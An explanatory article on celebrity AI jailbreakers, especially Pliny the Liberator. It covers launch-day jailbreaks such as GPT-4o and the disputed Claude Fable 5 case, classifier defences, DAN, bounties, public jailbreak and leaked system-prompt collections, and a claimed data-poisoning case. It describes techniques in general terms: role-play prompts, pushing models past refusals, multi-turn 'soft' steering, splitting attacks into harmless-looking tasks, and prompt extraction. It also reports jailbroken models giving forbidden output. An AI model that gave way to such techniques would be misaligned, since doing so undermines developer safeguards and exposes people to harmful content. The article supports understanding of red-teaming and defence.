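# Celebrity AI jailbreakers and the rewards for being first

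## What a jailbreak is and why the first one gets attention

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to produce something its developer trained or configured it to refuse. People have shared jailbreaks publicly since shortly after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. A few of these people, most under pseudonyms, now compete to break each new model as soon as it comes out. The best known posts as Pliny the Liberator. A day-one jailbreak is one made public within about a day of a model's release.

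On 13 May 2024, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its GPT-4o model at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time. Pliny posted a working jailbreak on X at 2:29 that afternoon. VentureBeat (2024) reported that until OpenAI patched the jailbreak, anyone could paste Pliny's text into ChatGPT and get it to write explicit song lyrics or attempt a diagnosis from an X-ray, both of which it normally declined to do.

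Two years later, Anthropic disputed a claim that its model Claude Fable 5 had been jailbroken. It had launched the model on 9 June 2026, saying it was "made safe for general use". Shortly afterwards, Pliny announced on X that they had "liberated" it, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. They posted screenshots on subjects from cybersecurity to explosives, along with a text that they presented as the model's internal instructions. By 12 June the story had reached the Spanish-language press, where Europa Press' *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026) reported as fact that a cybersecurity researcher had got past the model's filters in under two days. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Pliny's post showed no jailbreak of its safety systems. The two sides disagree partly about what happened and partly about which of the model's defences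 has to fail for it to count as a jailbreak.

### How a chatbot comes to refuse

Safeguards are everything that makes a deployed model refuse requests. They begin with training. A model trained only to be helpful will answer almost anything, so developers train it further to decline certain kinds of request. This makes refusal likely but doesn't guarantee it. Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, explained in The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT’s evil twin, DAN* (2023) that a chatbot produces a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives, and that a strange enough set-up can make compliance the plausible continuation.

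A system prompt is the developer's standing instructions, which a model receives before the user's message. According to SecurityWeek, the text that Pliny released for Fable 5 covered personality, tone and the rules for refusing. Jailbreakers often post such texts as trophies, but for Claude at least they have little security value, because Anthropic publishes its system prompts and doesn't try to stop people from extracting them.

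A classifier is a separate model, usually a smaller one, that screens the main model's inputs or outputs and blocks those it judges forbidden. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair built at Anthropic. One reads the user's message, and the other reads the answer as it is generated. After every token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates how likely the finished answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold. To train the pair, the researchers wrote out which kinds of content to allow and which to forbid, had a language model produce many examples, and taught the classifiers to tell them apart. In automated tests on chemical-weapons questions, the system refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them.

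In that design, the classifier that checked the answer had no access to the question, so an answer in coded language could look innocent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that closes much of this gap by checking the question and answer together.

Fable 5's new classifiers cover only cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model, though. They don't cover psychological manipulation, one of the subjects in Pliny's screenshots. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice.

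Anthropic's reply to Pliny depends on this division of labour. Its spokesperson told SecurityWeek that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models, and that getting past those refusals does not affect the classifiers. The company also said that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources. The first group need not have been faked, because Opus 4.8 would have answered any request that a classifier handed over. Unlike outsiders, Anthropic can check its own logs, but it also had an interest in defending a product that was three days old.

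Anthropic hasn't used the word consistently either. The spokesperson called a jailbreak "true" only if it gave meaningful help with high-risk activities. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) applied the term to any technique that bypasses a model's safeguards, and described the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported up to then as minor. By the later definition, Pliny may well have had a modest jailbreak.

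### One forbidden answer and a universal jailbreak

Suppose a library runs a chatbot that must never give away the ending of a novel. A reader who gets it to name the murderer in one detective story has found a jailbreak that works for one book. Another reader finds a way of asking that gets the full last chapter of nearly every novel in the catalogue. This is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many forbidden requests. Now suppose the librarians, as a precaution, also set the chatbot to refuse questions about how many chapters a book has. Getting the chapter count out of it is technically a jailbreak too, but a harmless one, because the count doesn't give away the ending.

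Anthropic grades real cases along the same lines. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. It calls a jailbreak minor if it gets only as far as that margin or slightly past it. A narrow harmful jailbreak brings out a specific dangerous behaviour, while a universal one brings out a whole class of them.

Universal jailbreaks matter most because an untrained person attempting a long, dangerous technical process would need detailed help at many steps and could not tell a right answer from a wrong one. A single alarming paragraph would be little use to them. Sharma and colleagues therefore include reliability and detail in their definition, and require a universal jailbreak to work on the vast majority of questions in its field.

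Jailbreaks of this kind take time to find when classifiers protect the model. The evidence comes mostly from red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, usually with the owner's permission, and from bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to a bounty worth up to $15,000 and challenged them to get a model to answer ten forbidden questions. After more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody had submitted a method that got all ten answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. Cunningham and colleagues report that later rounds produced four jailbreaks that answered every target question on the older classifier design, at an average of 27 hours' work by the finders' own count, and one on its replacement, which took 100 hours. Before Fable 5's launch, a bounty of over 1,000 hours produced none, although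 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, made progress towards one in a brief trial.

Few of those efforts would fit into a launch day. Attacks on less closely guarded subjects go much faster. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the AISI team's attacks, Davies says one model took roughly five hours to break on biological misuse and roughly ten minutes on other harmful subjects. So a model can look robust in an accurate system card, the safety report its developer publishes with it, and still produce toxic answers that appear in genuine screenshots on X soon after release. Davies adds that the team has broken every model it has tried, and that defenders have made far less progress with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, because an attacker can remove the safeguards.

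### From the iPhone to named jailbreakers

The term "jailbreak" comes from phones. Apple released the first iPhone in June 2007 with tight limits on what owners could install, and by the end of that year hobbyists had published a way around them. New versions of Apple's software led to new jailbreaks. George Hotz, known online as geohot, released one in October 2009, shortly after an Apple update. A jailbreak released in February 2013 was downloaded more than seven million times in four days, and six weeks later Apple fixed four of the six flaws it relied on. VentureBeat saw the same pattern among chatbot jailbreakers in 2024.

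A phone jailbreak was a program that owners could test by running it. A chatbot jailbreak is harder to verify because it often reaches the public as a screenshot, and the same text can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. Pliny told VentureBeat that when people say an old prompt has stopped working, retrying it a few times or changing a couple of words usually gets it working again.

DAN, short for "do anything now", was the first chatbot jailbreak to become widely known. It was a role-play prompt posted on Reddit in December 2022 by a 22-year-old student, who gave The Washington Post only a first name, Walker. The post rose to the top of the ChatGPT forum, and within days some users found that the prompt had stopped working. They suspected OpenAI of closing the loophole, so they reworded the prompt and numbered the new versions like software releases. DAN 5.0, by a different user,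 went viral in early 2023, when far more people had heard of ChatGPT. Most of the people who wrote the DAN prompts did not become famous.

Individual jailbreakers soon began to attract attention. *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) profiled Alex Albert, a computer science student who ran a website where visitors voted on jailbreaks. Albert also wrote a newsletter that, by his own account, had several thousand followers about two months after it started. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, reposted one of Albert's jailbreak posts and wrote that the company was considering a bounty programme.

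### Why launch day matters

Priority is the credit that goes to whoever is publicly first with a result, and a model launch offers very little of it. A release makes news once. Reporters are already writing about the model and the developer has just made its safety claims, so a screenshot that seems to contradict them is easy to add to the coverage. A month later, the same screenshot is less newsworthy because the announcement is old. Almost anyone can try to be first. Fable 5 came with ordinary paid subscriptions at no extra charge on its first day, so anyone with an account and some free hours could attempt a jailbreak. X shows the time of every post, which settles the order of claims, and VentureBeat could date Pliny's GPT-4o jailbreak to the minute.

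A timestamp shows when somebody posted, but not which model wrote the text in a screenshot or whether the method would work on a second question.

Pliny's single post got the headlines that week, while other evidence about Fable 5 got less attention. 0DIN (2026), a security group that tests models against a catalogue of known jailbreaks, found eleven that worked on Fable 5, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Eleven is a minimum, since Anthropic suspended access before the testing was complete. The comparison is good evidence of how much harder the models had become to break.

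0DIN named that post as the immediate cause of the suspension, which followed a US export-control order on 12 June. Anthropic traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's account is more likely, because Anthropic went through the report with both Amazon and the government, while outsiders had heard only of the viral jailbreak.

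Testers who work in private get little of this credit. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, government bodies, outside organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The public learned of that work from a few lines of company text. Some testers sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them to share what they found. Others practise coordinated disclosure, which means they tell the developer first and publish after an agreed time for repair. By then, interest in the launch has faded and someone else may have posted first.

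Someone who wants the credit therefore has good reason to look for a jailbreak they can find within hours, and to post it immediately.

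## The best-known jailbreakers and how their audiences grew

People were racing to be the first to break new models before Pliny joined in, and some of them used their own names. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Two days later Alex Albert, the student who ran the jailbreak-voting website, announced on Twitter (now X) that he had helped create the first jailbreak for it. Wired reported that spring that Alex Polyakov, chief executive of the security firm Adversa AI, had broken GPT-4 in a couple of hours. That is how long he took, not how soon after the release he succeeded, so the two accounts don't settle who was first.

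The publicity was useful to Polyakov's business. Albert went on to work for Anthropic, whose models are among those jailbreakers try to break. Security firms have continued to compete to be first to jailbreak new models. NeuralTrust, for example, announced a jailbreak of xAI's Grok 4 two days after its launch in July 2025, and one of GPT-5 within a day of its release the following month.

Few of the people who shared jailbreaks in the first year kept working on them for long. For *"Do Anything Now"* (2024), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, websites and open datasets, all posted between December 2022 and December 2023. They classed 1,405 of these as jailbreaks and found that only 28 accounts had kept improving theirs over more than 100 days.

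That figure describes the scene's first year and may be a poor guide to its size now. It counts accounts, and one person can run several. It also leaves out X, where Pliny built an audience. Even so, it suggests that very few of the hundreds of people who posted prompts kept posting for months, so anyone prepared to turn up at every launch had little competition.

### Pliny's start in 2023

The date of Pliny's first jailbreak is uncertain. In the May 2024 interview with VentureBeat, Pliny said they had started about nine months earlier, which would be around August 2023, and had never jailbroken anything before then. But the same article says Pliny's Discord server, BASI, was founded in May 2023, about three months before Pliny said they started.

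The later date fits better with the rest of the interview. Pliny recalled that the server's first members were a handful of Twitter friends who had noticed Pliny's early posts, so the posts must have come before the server. Pliny also said that members used to challenge each other to leak custom GPTs, the personalised versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI introduced in November 2023, whose instructions are normally hidden from users. The server may have existed in some form in May, but those challenges can't have begun until that winter.

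VentureBeat conducted the interview by direct message on X and printed it as a verbatim exchange, so this history is Pliny's own account. By then Pliny was known for jailbreaks of Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Phi. They listed their main skills as jailbreaks, extracting system prompts, and prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that a model will read. They said AI companies had been in touch and were "quite impressed". As far as they knew, no government or contractor had tried to buy a jailbreak from them.

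Pliny also said jailbreaking appealed to them because they disliked being told that they couldn't do something and saw each new jailbreak as a personal victory over AI companies' money and researchers. This helps to explain their audience, since one person with a keyboard beating a large company is an easy story to follow, and it continues with each new model.

### From X to Time magazine

Some of the attention came from people who disagree with Pliny. A personal blog post, *the man who breaks every ai in hours*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, who wrote on X on 21 January 2025 that no AI company on Earth could stop Pliny for 24 hours. Yudkowsky meant this as a criticism of the companies, because he saw the failures as a sign that they could not control what they were building. Pliny, by contrast, had told VentureBeat that guardrails were mostly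 futile and that developers would probably do better to remove them. Both camps have a reason to share a screenshot of a broken model.

In late August 2025, Time (2025) named Pliny one of the 100 most influential people in AI, listing them under "Thinkers" as a "Digital jailbreaker". The two-sentence entry, printed in the 8 September issue, mentions Pliny's habit of breaking models within hours of release, their following on X, and their work on jailbreaks with others on Discord. It names no particular model or jailbreak.

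The other "Thinkers" included Pope Leo XIV, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and two people whose work Pliny tries to defeat. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, had decided in May of that year that Claude 4 needed stricter safety measures than earlier models. Joanne Jang was then head of model behaviour at OpenAI. Her job included deciding what ChatGPT should refuse, and she got a full profile with an interview.

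Pliny's place on Time's list is good evidence of prominence but weak evidence of how well the jailbreaks worked. According to UVA Darden (2025), the business school of another person on the list, Time's editors and reporters reviewed the year's main AI stories and asked experts and industry leaders for recommendations. With that method, press coverage helps a person get onto the list, and being listed then gives more reporters a reason to take that person seriously.

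### What the follower counts show

Time put Pliny's following on X at more than 100,000. Other dated figures are hard to find. VentureBeat gave no number in May 2024, and the blog post that quotes Yudkowsky repeats "100,000+" without a date. If Pliny started around August 2023, the account passed 100,000 followers within about two years.

One dated figure can't show whether the audience grew steadily or in jumps. The GPT-4o jailbreak of May 2024, which made the news that month, and Yudkowsky's remark are both plausible causes of growth, but no published counts are available from just before and just after either event. The Time listing can't have caused the first 100,000, since the magazine reported that number in the listing itself.

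Albert's newsletter had a few thousand followers in early 2023. The comparison is rough, because following an account on X takes less commitment than subscribing to a newsletter, but the gap suggests that the audience for this work had become much larger by 2025.

### John V and the first major podcast

Pliny's first major podcast appearance was on 16 December 2025, in Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, alongside a collaborator who goes by John V. The producers altered both voices for "opsec" (operational security), the practice of keeping private details from leaking. Pliny said that they had begun by "just prompting" and posting jokes, and now found themselves at the frontier of cybersecurity.

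John V came to jailbreaking by a more academic route, through prompt engineering (wording instructions to a model) and the study of adversarial machine learning (research on inputs that make AI systems fail). They mentioned the work of Nicholas Carlini, a researcher known for attacks on image-recognition systems. John V said the field was so small that meeting Pliny was inevitable. The two began sharing research, then took on contracts together and became friends. The programme introduced the two as leaders of BT6, a previously low-profile group of 28 "white-hat" hackers, who attack systems to get them fixed.

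One of the hosts called Pliny the face of the organisation, and the two guests' different methods may be part of the reason. Pliny specialises in universal jailbreaks, often written as templates that other people can reuse. John V described a slower approach that they call a "soft" jailbreak, in which the attacker steers the model over many turns without setting off its defences. A template fits in a post, and a stranger can try it within a minute. A long conversation is harder to show and repeat, so it is less useful as publicity even when it works just as well.

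By this time Pliny's reputation was simpler than the record behind it. One host assumed that Pliny jailbreaks basically every model, and another recalled that GPT-5.1 had been jailbroken in about a day despite a refusal score of around 92%. The blog post goes further, claiming that no model from five leading companies has lasted 24 hours. Pliny was more modest in 2024, telling VentureBeat that some systems were much harder than others, especially those that accepted only voice or that wiped the whole conversation when a filter caught something. The blog's claim also doesn't distinguish between getting one forbidden answer and finding a universal jailbreak.

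A jailbreaker with no following can ignore a public challenge, or try it and fail, without anybody noticing, but people expect more of someone with a reputation like Pliny's. Pliny recalled on Latent Space that when Anthropic opened a public jailbreaking challenge in February 2025, people on Twitter called on Pliny to try it. Pliny started with a modified version of an old template and got through about four of what they remembered as eight levels before a fault in the challenge's interface caused confusion.

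The press has also changed how it describes Pliny. In 2024 VentureBeat called Pliny a "prolific prompter". In 2025 Time used the word "hacker", and Latent Space described Pliny as a leader of white-hat hackers. In June 2026 Europa Press called Pliny a cybersecurity researcher in its report on Claude Fable 5. Pliny's work may well have broadened over those two years, as the contracts with John V suggest, but the proof Pliny offered the public in 2026 was still a post on X with screenshots.

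### What a lasting pseudonym does

Time called Pliny an "anonymous hacker", though "pseudonymous" is more accurate. Readers can connect posts made under the same pseudonym, which they can't do with anonymous posts, so a pseudonym kept for years builds up a history as a real name does. Pliny was "Pliny the Prompter" when VentureBeat interviewed them and "Pliny the Liberator" by the time the magazine's list came out, but they kept the same X account, along with its followers and old posts. The DAN prompts, which had several authors, became famous without any one account getting the credit.

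That history affects how people receive new claims. If an account posts a jailbreak as text and thousands of readers find that it works in ChatGPT, those readers have some reason to believe the account when it later posts only a screenshot. They would have almost no reason to believe the same screenshot from a new account. Pliny's past successes make it more likely that he got something out of a new model, but they can't settle a dispute like the one over Fable 5.

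A pseudonym also offers protection. Asked in 2024 about legal trouble, Pliny said that some concern was wise, but that it was hard to know what to worry about because they knew of no clear laws on jailbreaking AI. AI companies had warned Pliny but never banned them. Keeping their legal name private makes it harder for strangers to harass them or for critics to complain to an employer. It probably hides them less from the AI companies, which can see what each account types into their models.

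Audiences can also learn something about a jailbreaker from the name they use. Pliny took theirs from Pliny the Elder, the Roman naturalist and naval commander who sailed towards the erupting Vesuvius in 79 AD and died there. They told VentureBeat that they admired his curiosity and bravery, and that Pliny the Elder was also one of their favourite beers. The name makes the jailbreaker seem like an explorer, which is more flattering than seeming like a vandal or thief.

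Because Pliny uses a pseudonym, outsiders have less to check. Albert's readers knew that he was a computer science student, and an employer could hire him on the strength of work published under his own name. Pliny's followers have no degree or job history to go on, only the posts and the word of people who have dealt with Pliny. Each successful launch-day jailbreak therefore matters more to Pliny than it would to a researcher with a university post, because Pliny's reputation rests mostly on these successes.

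## Public prompt collections and Discord communities

Posts on X soon become hard to find, so Pliny also keeps prompts in public collections that anyone can copy. The two best known are on GitHub, where programmers share files in project folders called repositories. L1B3RT4S (from *libertas*, Latin for liberty) holds jailbreak prompts, sorted by the company whose models they target. CL4R1T4S (from *claritas*, clarity) holds system prompts that people have extracted from commercial AI products.

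GitHub users can star a repository to bookmark it publicly. In September 2025, when L1B3RT4S was about a year old, *L1B3RT4S by elder-plinius*, a page on the open-source project tracker SourcePulse, listed 12,818 stars for the repository, including 1,345 from the previous 30 days.

CL4R1T4S is younger and has grown faster. Pliny created it on 4 March 2025, and the software index Ecosyste.ms recorded 1,346 stars seven weeks later. By May 2026 it had about 26,000, according to Beam's *elder-plinius/CL4R1T4S*, and other users had copied it to their own accounts 4,700 times. Star History's *jujumilk3/leaked-system-prompts* dates a rival collection to May 2023 and gives it 15,000 stars in November 2026. Pliny started almost two years later and still passed it, probably because they already had a large audience on X.

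A star takes one click, so these figures measure interest better than use. They also don't show who did the work. As SourcePulse's *CL4R1T4S by elder-plinius* explains, the collection depends on outsiders sending in what they have extracted, and their finds appear under Pliny's name. A related project, LeakHub, credits contributors more directly, with points and a place on a leaderboard. It counts a leaked prompt as verified once two users have confirmed it.

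### Use in research and products

Researchers have used the leaked system prompts as data. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) merged CL4R1T4S with three other public collections to get 407 prompts from 62 companies. CL4R1T4S held 66 files at the time, compared with the 231 they took from the largest collection. They sorted the text by purpose with a simple automatic classifier, which misclassified about a quarter of the passages they checked. About 58% of the words were instructions for using tools and following set procedures, and only about 5% dealt with safety.

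They also tested the accuracy of leaks by comparing five of Anthropic's published system prompts with leaked versions and measuring what share of the official five-word sequences appeared in each leak. The share was 88% for Claude Fable 5 and between 76% and 94% for three other models, but only 38% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The leaks were also much longer. The official Fable 5 text had 2,677 words and the leaked one 17,501. In all five cases, most of the leaked text concerned tools. If the extra text is genuine, leaked Claude prompts contain a good deal that Anthropic's published versions leave out. The overlap with the official wording is a reason to trust a leak, but outsiders have no official text to check the other 15,000 or so words of the Fable 5 leak against.

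Security researchers use leaked prompts to build realistic copies of commercial assistants. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of attacks that plant false information in an assistant's memory, reconstructs Claude's instructions from a leaked prompt and checks them against Anthropic's release notes. The prompt came from a rival to Pliny's collection, CL4R1T4S, so the study is evidence that public collections are useful, but not that researchers need Pliny's in particular.

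L1B3RT4S has a more direct commercial use. Promptfoo makes software that companies use to test their AI applications for weaknesses. Its documentation page *Pliny prompt injections for LLMs*, from 2025 or earlier, describes an optional test that downloads prompts from L1B3RT4S, sends a random selection (five by default) to the customer's chatbot and checks whether it refuses. The L1B3RT4S collection includes prompts written to defeat OpenAI's models. On 9 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo and said more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trusted its tools. OpenAI's *Red teaming*, a guide for developers, recommends the software. Neither company has published how many customers turn on the L1B3RT4S test.

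Other firms charge for similar material. 0DIN's *System Prompts* lists its catalogue of leaked system prompts as a feature of the paid plans only. Pliny could presumably have charged too.

### How giving prompts away earns status

Pliny can gain more recognition by giving a prompt away than by keeping it private. Strangers paste the prompt into a chatbot and get an answer the chatbot would normally refuse to give. Some of those who succeed repost the prompt or show friends the result.

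Authors usually lose credit when their prompts enter public collections. *Understanding Prompt Management in GitHub Repositories* (2025) examined 92 repositories and found that 67 of them existed to store large sets of prompts, usually without naming who wrote them. Pliny avoids this by putting a signature inside the prompt. The GPT-4o jailbreak of May 2024 told the model to include a divider in its answer, a row of symbols that spelled out Pliny's name. Anyone who posted a screenshot of the answer was advertising Pliny, even if they didn't mention where the prompt came from. VentureBeat printed the full prompt, including the signature.

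Anyone copying the prompt could delete the signature, but Pliny told Latent Space that the dividers also help the jailbreak work by disrupting the model's usual flow of text. Whether or not that is true, someone who doesn't understand why a prompt works can't tell which parts are safe to remove and will probably copy all of it.

When another prompt with the same divider appears months later, people who remember the first one recognise its author and are more willing to try the new one. If it works, the author's reputation grows further. Anybody can paste Pliny's divider into their own prompt, so the divider doesn't prove authorship. Readers have to check Pliny's account on X to confirm who wrote the prompt, which brings the account more visitors.

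### The precedent of software pirates

People competed for status by giving things away long before chatbots. In the "warez scene", groups of software pirates removed the copy protection from commercial programs, raced to release them first, and gave them away. *The politics of contraband* (Rehn, 2004) describes this as a set of "honor economies", in which members work for standing among their peers. Rehn had earlier studied the pirates at first hand for the book *Electronic Potlatch*, which analyses their competitive giving. A potlatch is a ceremony among Indigenous peoples of North America's Pacific Northwest coast at which hosts gain rank by giving away wealth.

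Eric Raymond, a programmer known for writing about open-source software, explained in *The Hacker Milieu as Gift Culture* why programmers' rank might depend on what they give away. Programmers have no serious shortage of disk space, network capacity or computing power, and they share software freely, so having more of these things impresses nobody, and reputation among peers is the only measure of success left. Jailbreak prompts fit this argument well, since a prompt is a few lines of text that anyone can copy for free.

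Chandra argues in *Order in the Warez Scene* that playful competition also helped the pirates organise and govern themselves for more than three decades without economic incentives or outside law. The scene tried to keep money out altogether, and Eve (2020) notes that it refused to work with sites that charged for access. Its members competed for prestige rather than money.

Celebrity jailbreakers differ from the pirates in two ways. First, the pirates competed for the respect of other pirates, who could judge how hard a release had been. Pliny's audience also includes journalists, security companies and AI developers, many of whom can't judge the difficulty of a jailbreak but can offer publicity or paid work. Second, a pirated program keeps working after its publisher improves the copy protection on the next version, while a jailbreak may stop working on the product it was written for, because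 the developer can change a chatbot overnight. A jailbreaker who wants to stay known therefore has to keep producing new jailbreaks.

### The BASI server

Discord is a chat service divided into communities called servers. Pliny's server, BASI, dates from 2023. In its early days, members competed to leak custom GPTs and made up red-teaming games for each other. Pliny told VentureBeat that the server was meant to teach prompt engineering and jailbreaking, advance research, and ultimately help bring about "Benevolent ASI", an artificial superintelligence that treats people well. The server evidently takes its name from this phrase.

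The Discord server had close to 40,000 members by December 2025, according to John V on Latent Space. Another account gives over 20,000, which may be an older figure. Both numbers are much larger than the number of regular participants, because Discord keeps counting people who join once and never post.

BASI still runs competitions, with small prizes and occasional outside partners. Pliny said the only rule for partners is that everything must be open source, a demand Pliny also makes of AI companies that hold jailbreaking contests. Some members who learned jailbreaking on the server have come back to thank Pliny for it. BASI does more for Pliny's standing than a list of followers could, because it trains newcomers who know whom they learned from and brings together thousands of people who can try a new prompt soon after it appears.

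Some of the server's silent members may be collecting material for AI security start-ups. John V said on the podcast that several of these companies "actively scrape" the server, which means they copy its messages automatically, and use the material to build products that block attacks. John V didn't name any of them. The claim is plausible, since such companies need new attacks and the server is free to join. But John V has an interest in making it, because it supports BT6's view that the industry depends on work that hackers give away.

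### Did published prompts get into training data?

Developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text, so a popular prompt collection may well end up in the training data. Pliny seems to enjoy the idea, and told Latent Space that the more AI companies train their models against L1B3RT4S, the more deeply Pliny's signature becomes embedded in them.

*Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) makes the most detailed claim. It reports that R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, dropped its restrictions in response to a prompt that referred to Pliny's work, without a live internet connection. Pliny and Marco Figueroa, who works on AI security at 0DIN, concluded that DeepSeek had trained R1 on Pliny's repository, which they said contained jailbreaks for more than 25 models. They called this a real-world case of data poisoning, which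 means planting text where a developer will collect it for training, to change a model's behavior.

The observation shows only that Pliny's name was probably in R1's training data, since R1 had no internet access and couldn't have looked it up. The name could have come from many sources other than the repository, including the VentureBeat article, which had been online for eight months. Figueroa and Pliny did not examine DeepSeek's training data.

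Their test also doesn't show whether Pliny's text weakened R1's safeguards, because those were already weak. Fortune (2025) reported that R1 failed a test in which researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on it. R1 might therefore have complied with a similar request about someone who didn't exist. Figueroa and Pliny could easily have checked this by replacing Pliny's name with an invented one, but they describe no such comparison.

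They also cite a prediction as support. In late July 2024 Dominick Romano, who hosted weekly discussions of AI on X, suggested that planted text would take around six months to affect new models. Figueroa announced the R1 finding on 29 January 2025, almost exactly six months later. The match means little, because Romano was talking about the time between planting text and seeing its effects, while the six months here run from his remark. Both authors also had something to gain from the conclusion, which made Pliny look influential and advertised a danger that 0DIN sells protection against.

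Pliny also told Latent Space that their divider had shown up in WhatsApp messages unrelated to the prompt, presumably written by Meta's AI assistant. A model is very unlikely to produce such a distinctive row of symbols by chance, so if it did so unasked, it had almost certainly seen the divider many times in training. However, Pliny gave no examples on the programme, and the case would be more convincing if someone documented it.

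Even a confirmed case wouldn't show that the signature makes models easier to break. A developer that wants a model to resist known jailbreaks may train it on those jailbreaks, paired with refusals. The model would then learn to associate Pliny's signature with refusing.

### What openness gives to defenders and attackers

Defenders can use free prompts as ready-made tests, as Promptfoo's product does, and developers can train new models to resist them. Pliny believes Anthropic did this with a template written for Claude 3 Opus. Pliny told Latent Space that by February 2025 the company had trained so heavily against the template that Pliny had to modify it for Anthropic's public challenge. 0DIN's tests also fit this pattern, since far fewer known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 than on earlier Claude models. But Fable 5 also had new classifiers, so training against published prompts can't explain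 the whole improvement.

Researchers have also used public jailbreaks to test detectors. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) draws on Jailbreak Chat, the voting site that Alex Albert ran, to simulate how the mix of attacks changed during 2023. The simulated users include novices, who want a working jailbreak quickly and tend to choose those with the most votes, and experienced users, who follow whatever is gaining votes fastest. If real users behave this way, the votes that reward an author also lead novices to the author's prompt. However, the researchers assumed this behavior and had no record of which prompts people actually used.

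Public collections are less useful for studying the strongest attacks. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measures how well models perform after a jailbreak, using 28 jailbreaks chosen to cover realistic techniques. They came from Anthropic's bug bounty, British and American government institutes, and academic papers. Nineteen disguised the text with ciphers. A chatbot tested only with well-known public prompts could therefore pass easily and still be vulnerable to a skilled attacker.

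The evidence of misuse is patchier. In 2024 VentureBeat found that BASI members had bypassed an image generator's restrictions on public figures to make and share pictures of Taylor Swift drinking alcohol. The pictures showed her without her consent, though they weren't explicit. Pliny responded that careful red teaming is the best chance of finding harmful flaws before they get out of hand.

Guests on Latent Space discussed a more serious case. In late 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to carry out attacks by splitting the work into small tasks that each looked harmless. John V said Pliny had publicly described this method eleven months earlier. If so, Anthropic had nearly a year's warning, but anyone planning an attack could also have learned the method from Pliny's post. Nobody on the programme offered evidence that the hackers had read it, and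 they could easily have thought of the method themselves.

Documented benefits outnumber documented harms, but that comparison overstates the case for openness. Researchers cite their sources and companies describe their products, while fraudsters have no reason to reveal where they got a prompt.

Public prompts probably do little for someone who wants help with a chemical weapon from a well-guarded model, since even skilled testers have needed many hours to find a jailbreak that gets the model to answer every question. They are more useful to people who couldn't write a jailbreak themselves and want something that is blocked only by a model's ordinary refusals. Even if jailbreakers waited for a repair before publishing, it wouldn't protect everyone. OpenAI can patch ChatGPT for all its users at once, but a small company running an older open-weight model may never update it, and the prompt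 that breaks it will still be online.

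## Grants, contracts, sponsorships and refused payments

Pliny gives their prompts away and has earned money instead from grants, donations and contracts, though the amounts are not public. Prizes and bug bounties are far better documented, but Pliny declined the best-known one.

### Grants and donations

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave Pliny an unrestricted grant.

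His firm also named Pliny a recipient of its Open Source AI Grants on 26 June 2025. In *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation*, Radovanovic and Bornstein (2025) describe a programme for hackers, researchers and small teams working outside the major AI labs. They list Pliny's subject as the boundaries of AI systems and prompt engineering techniques. The other recipients included the makers of SWE-bench, which tests how well models fix real software problems, and Andy Ayrey, who runs a semi-autonomous AI agent called truth_terminal. Radovanovic and Bornstein give no amount for any of the eight projects.

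Andreessen Horowitz stresses that this money is a grant and not an investment, and Pliny owes the firm no return. A grant can still influence someone who hopes for another, and the firm makes its money by investing in technology companies. But the firm probably had little need to steer Pliny, who was already calling for open AI research before the grant.

The announcement came two months before Time put Pliny on its list, so the listing can't have prompted it. Pliny's public experiments and following on X are more likely reasons.

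Pliny also takes donations. They told Latent Space that they were happy to accept donations and grants and would put the money towards their mission. The total donated is not public.

### Contract work and BT6

When VentureBeat asked about their income in May 2024, Pliny said they did contract work, "including some red teaming". Pliny has also done short-term contract work for OpenAI, whose models they regularly jailbreak in public. The fee is not public.

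BT6, the hacker group that Pliny leads with John V, also takes on clients. When Latent Space asked about the group's business, John V called Pliny the "poster boy" for AI hackers around the world and said that they get interesting offers. This is the most direct link anyone in the group has drawn between Pliny's fame and paid work, although John V didn't say how many offers came or what they were worth.

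BT6's paid work differs from what Pliny posts on X. The group tests whole systems, including any email account, browser or other tool that a company has connected to its model. Pliny gave the example of an AI agent that knows a grandmother's credit card number and leaks it through a hole elsewhere in the system. The group always recommends repairing the surrounding system before retraining the model. Pliny said they try to avoid jobs that would change a model's personality or restrict it further.

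That rule lets Pliny earn money from security work without helping to build the refusals they campaign against. It must be hard to follow in practice, because a client that learns how an attacker manipulated its chatbot can respond by making the chatbot refuse more.

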